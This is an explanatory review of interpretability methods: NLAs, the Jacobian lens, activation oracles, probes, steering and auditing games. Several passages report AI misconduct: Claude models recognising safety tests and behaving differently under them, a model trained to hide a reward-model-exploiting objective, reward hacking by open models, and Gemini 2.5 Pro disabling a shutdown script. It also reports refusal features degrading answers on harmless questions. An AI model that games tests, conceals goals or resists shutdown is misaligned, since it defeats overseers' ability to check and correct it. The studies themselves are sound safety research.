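In Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the OpenAI team used GPT-4 to label every one of those neurons. An explainer model receives passages that activate a neuron, together with the activation on each token, and writes a short description. A simulator model then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations, a, and the predicted ones, p:

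r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that a passage of 100 tokens contains "stop" six times: twice after "don't", twice after "won't" and twice in "bus stop". The activation is 10 on the four tokens that fit and 0 on all others. If the simulator predicts 10 wherever a description applies, three possible descriptions score as follows:

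| Description | Tokens it picks out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | The right four | 1.00 |
| The word "stop" | The right four and two wrong ones | 0.81 |
| "stop" after "don't" | Two of the right four | 0.70 |

The broad description scores well even though a third of its predicted activations are wrong. It would score a perfect 1 on a passage without bus stops. EleutherAI warns that this kind of scoring favours descriptions that are too broad.

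Even so, the vast majority of the GPT-2 descriptions scored poorly, as OpenAI acknowledged, and GPT-4 did worse than people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and when a more capable model wrote them.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly. One test checks whether a neuron is active on every text that refers to the concept in its description, and on no others. The other intervenes on the neuron to see whether the model uses it to handle that concept. Even the descriptions given with the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described.

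Methods have since improved. Transluce, a research organisation, trained a dedicated explainer and simulator, generated several descriptions for each neuron and kept the best. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic labelling to the features of sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's 2026 neuron descriptions passed tests much like those that GPT-4's descriptions had failed.

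### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the residual stream at one token in one text, whereas a neuron's label summarises the neuron's activity over many texts. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues). An NLA works somewhat like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that the code in the middle is a few short paragraphs of English.

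An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a list of activations, h, in place of one of the words in its prompt, and writes a description, z. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a list of numbers, R(z). Training tries to make R(z) as close to h as possible, and the result is usually given as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

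FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "a recipe for soup" for every football report, and the reconstructor had learned to turn those words into football activations, the error would be just as low as with a true description. The text doesn't have to be readable either. In some early runs, it degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

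The descriptions are readable mainly because training begins with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it many snippets of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then started rewarding the verbalizer for good reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

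An NLA's descriptions therefore start from one model's guesses about another. A 2026 Alignment Forum post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tests how much those guesses matter, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers first gave every starting summary an extra sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because text that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

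They then had Claude fill the starting summaries with false statements. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, although a grader judged 99.3% of its claims to be false. Even in the normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as reconstruction improved. One likely reason is that descriptions usually end by quoting the last token correctly, and most of the reconstruction accuracy comes from that quote. The false claims may also vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor can learn to use. Qwen2.5-7B is a dated model and the training set was small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger NLAs, but the experiment shows that an NLA can reach a high FVE with almost no true statements.

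### Case studies from Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training, sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. They point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are mostly useful for comparing NLAs.

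The case studies are more persuasive, at least where other evidence supports them. Anthropic used NLAs in its assessment of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

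In another case, they gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a code-execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the question. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. Their interpretation seems reasonable, but the graph supports only the claim about the arithmetic.

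Researchers can also test an NLA's description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its line often ended in "mouse" or "house". However, the steering succeeded only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect.

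"Mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but also told it that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers much more common. The behaviour was fragile, though, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

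Anthropic also wanted to know whether the model recognises safety tests without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as test-aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%. The measured rate fell when the team made the prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations away from test awareness. These changes suggest that the measure tracks something real, but they don't show how much. On a scenario about blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test, and even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

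### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many obviously false statements about the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a source that the passage never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, this NLA's claims were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about names and 24% about other details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that even the false claims usually relate to the text. They advise reading for themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. They developed this advice by checking claims about the text. Nobody can check a claim about what the model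 "suspects" in the same way, so it is uncertain whether the advice applies to such claims.

The NLAs for Claude models made false claims at a roughly constant rate throughout training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that for three open models, unsupported claims instead became more common as reconstruction improved. They also found that 76% to 93% of the claims from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a second model that saw only the descriptions could classify the texts with 79% to 86% accuracy, and could pick the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

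A description can therefore be both useful and false. One text in the study gives a performer's real surname as Grizzell. The NLA's description included "Ellis", "Gellell" and "Ellzell", which are all wrong, but two of them look similar to the real name, which could help a reconstructor. A claim that the text doesn't support may also be true of the model, which could have inferred something the text doesn't state.

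Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor must give a single answer, and left and right average to zero, so the description earns no more reward than a blank one. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, along with the description. If the copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

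### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method without a second language model. The Jacobian lens asks which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers calculate how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would affect the final layer at that position and every later one, t′, and average the result over positions and a thousand texts:

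J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result and apply the model's final step, which gives every token a score. The readout is the few tokens with the highest scores. An older method, the logit lens, applies the final step directly to h. It works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model uses a different internal format.

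In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the copied sentence, the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. The final layers showed only the next piece of the sentence.

Interventions support these readouts. When the model had silently chosen a sport, the readout was "Soccer". The researchers exchanged the soccer direction for the rugby one, and the model then named rugby. In trials over 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split a broader representation of each concept into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

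The lens seems to find content that the model is ready to put into words. It misses most of the rest, because this kind of content accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in the activations. A concept may therefore be active in the model even if its word is missing from the readout. The readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and Barez and colleagues put the informative range for Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

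Averaging is another source of error. If a direction raises the score of "seven" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens shows no effect. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives when such an average is close to the best possible linear readout and how nonlinear effects make it deviate.

The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit into one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to longer expressions and tests it by swapping activations and checking whether the ranking of candidates changes accordingly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more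 reliably than the original lens, though they call the work preliminary. It also filters out spurious tokens, so a cleaner readout may partly reflect the filter, much as a realistic feature visualisation partly reflects the constraints used to produce it.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle answers a researcher's specific question, whereas an NLA or a lens may not show the relevant fact. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to fine-tune a copy of the model under study to take activations and a question as input and reply in ordinary language. A researcher might ask what language a text is in, or whether the model treats a conversation as a test.

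The oracle never learns to express doubt, so it often answers when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an evaluation in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed the training in four ways, which made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

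The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, made up a story about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider such inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, because the oracle can build them around the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against one such effect by asking "evaluation or deployment?" in both orders and averaging the results. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also miss particular concepts that are present.

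The methods fail in different ways:

| Method | Result | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron label | One description for all of a neuron's activity | Too broad or too narrow; no account of what the neuron does to the output |
| NLA | Free text about one activation | Invented details; wording that only its own reconstructor understands |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | Omits most of the activation; noisy in early layers |
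| Activation oracle | An answer to one question | Confident guesses; answers suggested by the question; blind spots |

The lens is the least likely of these to produce a made-up explanation, because it only multiplies the activation by fixed numbers. Its output is a list of words, which the reader has to interpret. In some safety tests the list included "fake" and "fictional". The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model recognised the test, but the list doesn't show what "fake" refers to.

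### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A verbalizer or oracle is a language model with a great deal of knowledge of its own. Activations also contain much of the input text, so the model can work out what the text was and answer from that and its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two older methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better method, with activations, averaged 64%, the same as a Llama model that received the text but no activations, so the benchmark could not show that either method read anything beyond the input.

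The team then trained a model on biographies of invented people, with invented foods and sports. The model learned the facts, but neither method recovered a single one from its activations. When the team taught the facts to the verbalizer and not to the model under study, the two methods gave the expected answer 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the topic. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each topic had at most ten possible answers, but a faithful method should have found none of the facts in the model's activations.

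Newer methods do better on a similar test. Researchers have trained copies of one model to hint at different secret words without saying them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when three such copies were given the same text, the NLA produced three different answers, which it could not have done by reconstructing the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each altered copy and had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most copies.

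### Who checks the explainer?

If people cannot understand a network without help from another network, they may not be able to tell whether the help is any good. A third network could grade the explanations, but then someone would have to check the grader. Many of the figures above already depend on a language model's judgement of which claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their grader for test awareness against 186 descriptions that two of them had marked by hand, and found 97% agreement. This is good evidence that the grader marks descriptions as a person would, but the descriptions could still be wrong.

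Reconstructing an activation from its description tests the description without human judgement, but measures only how much information it carries. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies one book without describing its contents.

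Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims by changing one at a time to something false. In an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, it noticeably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed many things that the activation was known to contain. In toy models whose contents Dingeto knew exactly, the verbalizer and reconstructor always developed private codes, in which the wording was false but the reconstructor still used it correctly. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true claims but could make little use of these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. Using an independent reconstructor seems a stronger test,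 because translation may preserve a false but consistent statement.

Dingeto also proposes training the model under study so that a simple probe can read certain facts from its activations. With such a probe, a true claim about these facts received a higher score than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, and it requires changing the model.

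Other interpretability methods can supply independent evidence, but some are less independent than they look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that SAE features generally support their NLAs' descriptions. However, a person or a language model labels each SAE feature by looking at its top examples, and the label inherits the problems of that method. The malformed training examples behind the Russian answers are much better evidence, because anyone can read them without trusting an NLA. Experiments in which changing a description changes the model's answer in a predicted direction are also much better evidence.

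When researchers plant a fact in a model, they know the right answer, so they can show that a method can extract something that is not in the text. They cannot show how often it would do so for behaviour that nobody planted, because narrow training may leave unusually strong traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not help a predictor work out how edits to a prompt would change a model's natural behaviour, although all three had helped in audits of models with planted flaws. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but among the edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

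## Do explanations help people predict, repair or oversee a model?

An explanation of a neural network can be accurate and still not be worth the effort of finding it. People can try a model on more inputs to predict what it will do, train a classifier to block harmful requests, or reword a prompt to get a better answer. These methods usually take much less work than figuring out what happens inside the model, so a fair test compares the explanation with the best simpler alternative.

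### Predicting a model's outputs

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) asked people to predict the outputs of two kinds of classifier. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person had a high income. Participants studied some of the classifier's predictions, took a test, studied predictions that came with explanations, and took another test. The tests showed no explanations, because an explanation of an output can reveal the output. In a separate experiment, participants saw the classifier's output for one input and predicted its output for a slightly altered version.

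Of the five kinds of explanation, only two clearly helped, and each in only some of the tests. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, helped people predict the income classifier's output. Explanations that pointed to typical training examples helped them predict how altering an input would affect a model's output. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help.

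In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a larger study with 1,150 participants, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested heatmaps that mark the influential parts of an image. The heatmaps helped people notice that a classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background. They also helped with a classifier that sorted leaves, which most people can't do themselves. But on ordinary ImageNet photographs, people who saw heatmaps were no better at predicting the network's output than people who didn't. A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered, but not which features of that part mattered. It can therefore reveal that a classifier relies on snow, but not why it confuses two similar animals.

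An easier alternative to explaining a language model's internals is to ask the model for its reasons. The experiments described earlier found that stated reasons can improve predictions of a model's answers, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs. The two studies used different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests that looking inside a model is currently the better way to predict its answers.

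### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether probes could extract properties such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length from a layer.

To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects messages, labels each one as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations h at one layer. The probe then computes

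score = w · h + b

and flags a message if the score is above zero. One simple recipe sets w to the average activations on harmful messages minus the average on harmless ones. Suppose that the layer has only two entries, and that the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages is (2, 1), where w · h is 4, so the researcher sets b to −4. A new message with activations (2.5, 6) scores 5 − 4 = 1, and the probe flags it.

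Once trained, the probe needs only one weighted sum, so it takes far less compute than having a second language model read the text. Researchers can also use it without an explanation of what the direction w means or whether the model uses it. If all the harmful examples were short, the probe may have learned to detect short messages. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argues that a probe used only as a classifier should count as a rival to interpretability, not an example of it.

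### Probes against sparse autoencoders

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether probes detect harmful intent in requests more reliably when they can read only a few SAE features. If those features stand for recognisable concepts, the probe should have less opportunity to rely on incidental properties such as length. Ordinary probes were close to perfect, even on kinds of request that were missing from their training examples. Probes on a few SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

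Marks didn't think this was a fair test of SAEs. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers are more robust when they depend on few concepts, so even a dictionary that perfectly decomposed the activations into readable concepts might not make a probe generalise better. He would have preferred an experiment in which a person reads the feature labels and rules out the irrelevant ones, since that would use the person's understanding. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a method that does worse than ordinary probes at it has a problem whatever the reason. The researcher would have accepted a small gap, but thought a large one suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, or that "harmful intent" isn't a single concept inside the model. The researcher also stressed that this was only one of several disappointments.

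Detecting a behaviour without explaining it has become practical. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a remembered solution. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. They report that their probes generalise well beyond those examples and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning.

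To learn what the direction represents, the team looked at the internet text that activates it most. One passage describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another describes an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its output. These examples suggest that the direction represents a concept and is not an accident, although top examples have misled researchers before. The team also found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its examples of hacking include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, so the figure may include some fairly mild behaviour. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, which is a reason to want independent replication.

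### Steering

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared ways of doing this on two Gemma 2 models. The model had to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it brought in the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero.

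Asking for the concept in the prompt did best, averaging about 0.89. Directions computed from differences between averages scored 0.24, and SAE features scored 0.17. SAEs also did much worse than simple probes at detecting concepts.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that steering depends on what a feature does to the output. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, which often doesn't match its effect on the output. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with trained methods. Shone and Dunlap chose plain neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons steered about as well as trained methods, without labelled examples.

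Prompting is still much simpler, but it doesn't suit every purpose. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Telling the model in the prompt that it wasn't being tested might well have made it more suspicious.

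This is one of the best examples of work on a model's internals solving an important problem, but it required very little explanation. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not work better. Steering can also have side effects. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty of such work is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness.

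### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up a game in which players search a model for hidden flaws. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. To do this, they used invented research documents describing 52 such errors, for example that graders give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to conceal its objective.

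Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to get the model to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the outcome doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The training data may have mattered more. Marks has since noted that ordinary semantic search, which finds documents by similarity of meaning, did well in this game. He concludes that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

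The researchers also tried "fuzzing", which means adding noise to a model's activations in the hope that it will reveal what it is hiding. At the best noise level, the model revealed its objective in about 0.7% of answers to probing questions, compared with 0.1–0.2% without noise. Marks warns against dismissing the method on this evidence, because training had given the model something like a reflex to avoid the topic, and noise might work better on a model that has to plan how to hide its objective.

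Later tests replaced the human teams with AI agents. *AuditBench* (2026) collects 56 models with planted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models deny when asked. Tools that read the models' internals could help an agent, but agents did best with tools that put many varied prompts to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, report that agents with NLAs did better than agents with other tools on a benchmark that required a complete investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. The agents with NLAs could succeed without the model's training data. No team in the earlier game had access to the model's internals but not to its training data. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons also help an auditor identify behaviours that someone has trained into a model.

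### The traces of narrow training

All these games require someone to plant the flaw, usually by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on examples of one kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that such training makes the flaw too easy to find.

The researchers took 33 models with planted properties, among them models that believed false facts, gave risky financial advice or loved cats. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the planted property. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the altered model's and averaged the result:

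δ = average of (h_altered − h_original)

δ often revealed the training topic, although it should have contained little of interest if training had affected only relevant inputs. When the team converted δ into words, the list for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added a multiple of δ to the altered model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

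An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cats, the model can reduce its error by shifting its activations towards cats on every input. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though the model then sometimes learned the planted property less well.

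So a method that finds a planted flaw may be detecting the crude way someone planted it. A flaw that arose during a developer's ordinary training, from millions of varied examples, might leave no such constant shift. This doubt applies most to methods that compare a model with its original version, because the comparison isolates the shift, and less to the auditing game's searches of training data. A useful check is to repeat a test on models whose planted examples were diluted with ordinary text.

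### Tracing misaligned answers to their source

OpenAI has used SAE features to investigate why a model gives bad answers. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) started with a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly. They collected 35 pairs, each made up of a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, and looked for the features that caused the difference.

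Their SAE has about two million features, too many to remove one at a time. They therefore estimated the effect of each removal from a gradient. Let L be the loss on an answer, which is higher when the model finds that answer less likely. If a feature has direction d, the activations are a, their usual average is ā and the gradient of L is g, then replacing the feature with its average value changes L by about

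−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Suppose the activations exceed the average by 3 along d, and the gradient along d is −0.2. Removing the feature would then raise the loss by 0.6, which would multiply the answer's probability by about 0.55 (e^−0.6). If the same calculation gives 0.1 for the acceptable answer, the difference is 0.5. The researchers averaged this difference over all the pairs and kept the top 100 features.

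Many of these features had obvious associations, such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral". Steering with them often made the misaligned model behave better or a normal model behave worse. It did so more than steering with features the team had chosen because their activations differed most between the two models.

In a second case, a model sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. The top feature was the same as in the first case. It is active on heated political argument and promotes words like "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found the shared feature surprising because the two faults look so different.

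The comparison shows that attribution is a good way to choose among SAE features. But the researchers didn't test these features against a direction computed from good and bad answers, which might have steered the model just as well, so they didn't show that the investigation needed an SAE. Such a direction would not have given them a readable list of candidate causes, though, or made it obvious that the two faults shared a cause.

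Investigators can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of mathematics problems in a computer terminal, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. In some runs it disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction had priority, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not investigate further.

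### Repairing a model

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that an explanation showing where something goes wrong did not show where to fix it.

The work they examined uses causal tracing to locate facts in a model. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Seattle" back, the fact supposedly passes through that layer. Traces often pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, and editing the weights there changed the facts the model stated, which seemed to confirm the explanation.

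Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, and found practically no relation between how strong the trace was in a layer and how well editing that layer worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best where the trace is strongest. The choice of layer made a large difference, but the trace for a particular fact was almost no help in choosing one. They tried several other definitions of editing, and only one showed some connection with tracing. Even for that one, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the trace did. Someone who always edits the layer that works best on average therefore doesn't need tracing.

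The explanation may still have been true. Tracing measures where existing information can restore an answer, whereas an edit adds new information and can do so anywhere before the model answers. A related reason comes from Makelov and colleagues' account of patching, in which a small edit can create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In either case, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

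Some repairs follow from an explanation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates – November 2025*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. The model answered all of them correctly, but its score fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement before each question suggested that the user intended harm. The researchers found that features for harm interact with a refusal feature and reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised the score to 93%. This strongly supports the explanation, but it is not a desirable repair, because the model was withholding help from people who had signaled bad intentions, and deleting the statement would have been an easier way to raise the score.

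Marks's best-known repair was to a classifier that he and his colleagues had trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training examples, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to use gender. They repaired it with a method called SHIFT, in which a person reads the labels of the features that the classifier depends on and switches off those related to gender. This largely removed the bias without any examples of female professors or male nurses. Another researcher later showed that a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, works about as well. Marks accepted the result and added that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounts to deleting those words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails.

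Explanations can also show that a repair has failed. Developers use "unlearning" to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and usually judge it by whether the model now fails questions on the subject. Testing only the model's answers could easily miss knowledge that is still there but hidden. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the models' neurons helped to show how the methods hid it.

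Over a longer period, interpretability has influenced how people design models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts, describes how Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining a network to build a leading image classifier in 2013. The discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Both are real contributions, though it is hard to know how soon trial and error would have found the same improvements.

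### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal because of results like these. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. SAEs still had large errors that showed no sign of going away, backup components made ablations hard to interpret, and most methods worked poorly on models that run for a long time and use tools. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

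The team now bases each project on a "proxy task", an objective test, such as finding a planted goal, that stands in for a larger aim. It tries the simplest methods first. It regrets measuring progress in its 2024 SAE research by how accurately and sparsely an SAE reconstructs activations, because nobody knew how much a given improvement in those numbers mattered. It says it learned more from a few practical tasks. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

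One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects would have stopped Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. It suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploration is making progress.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

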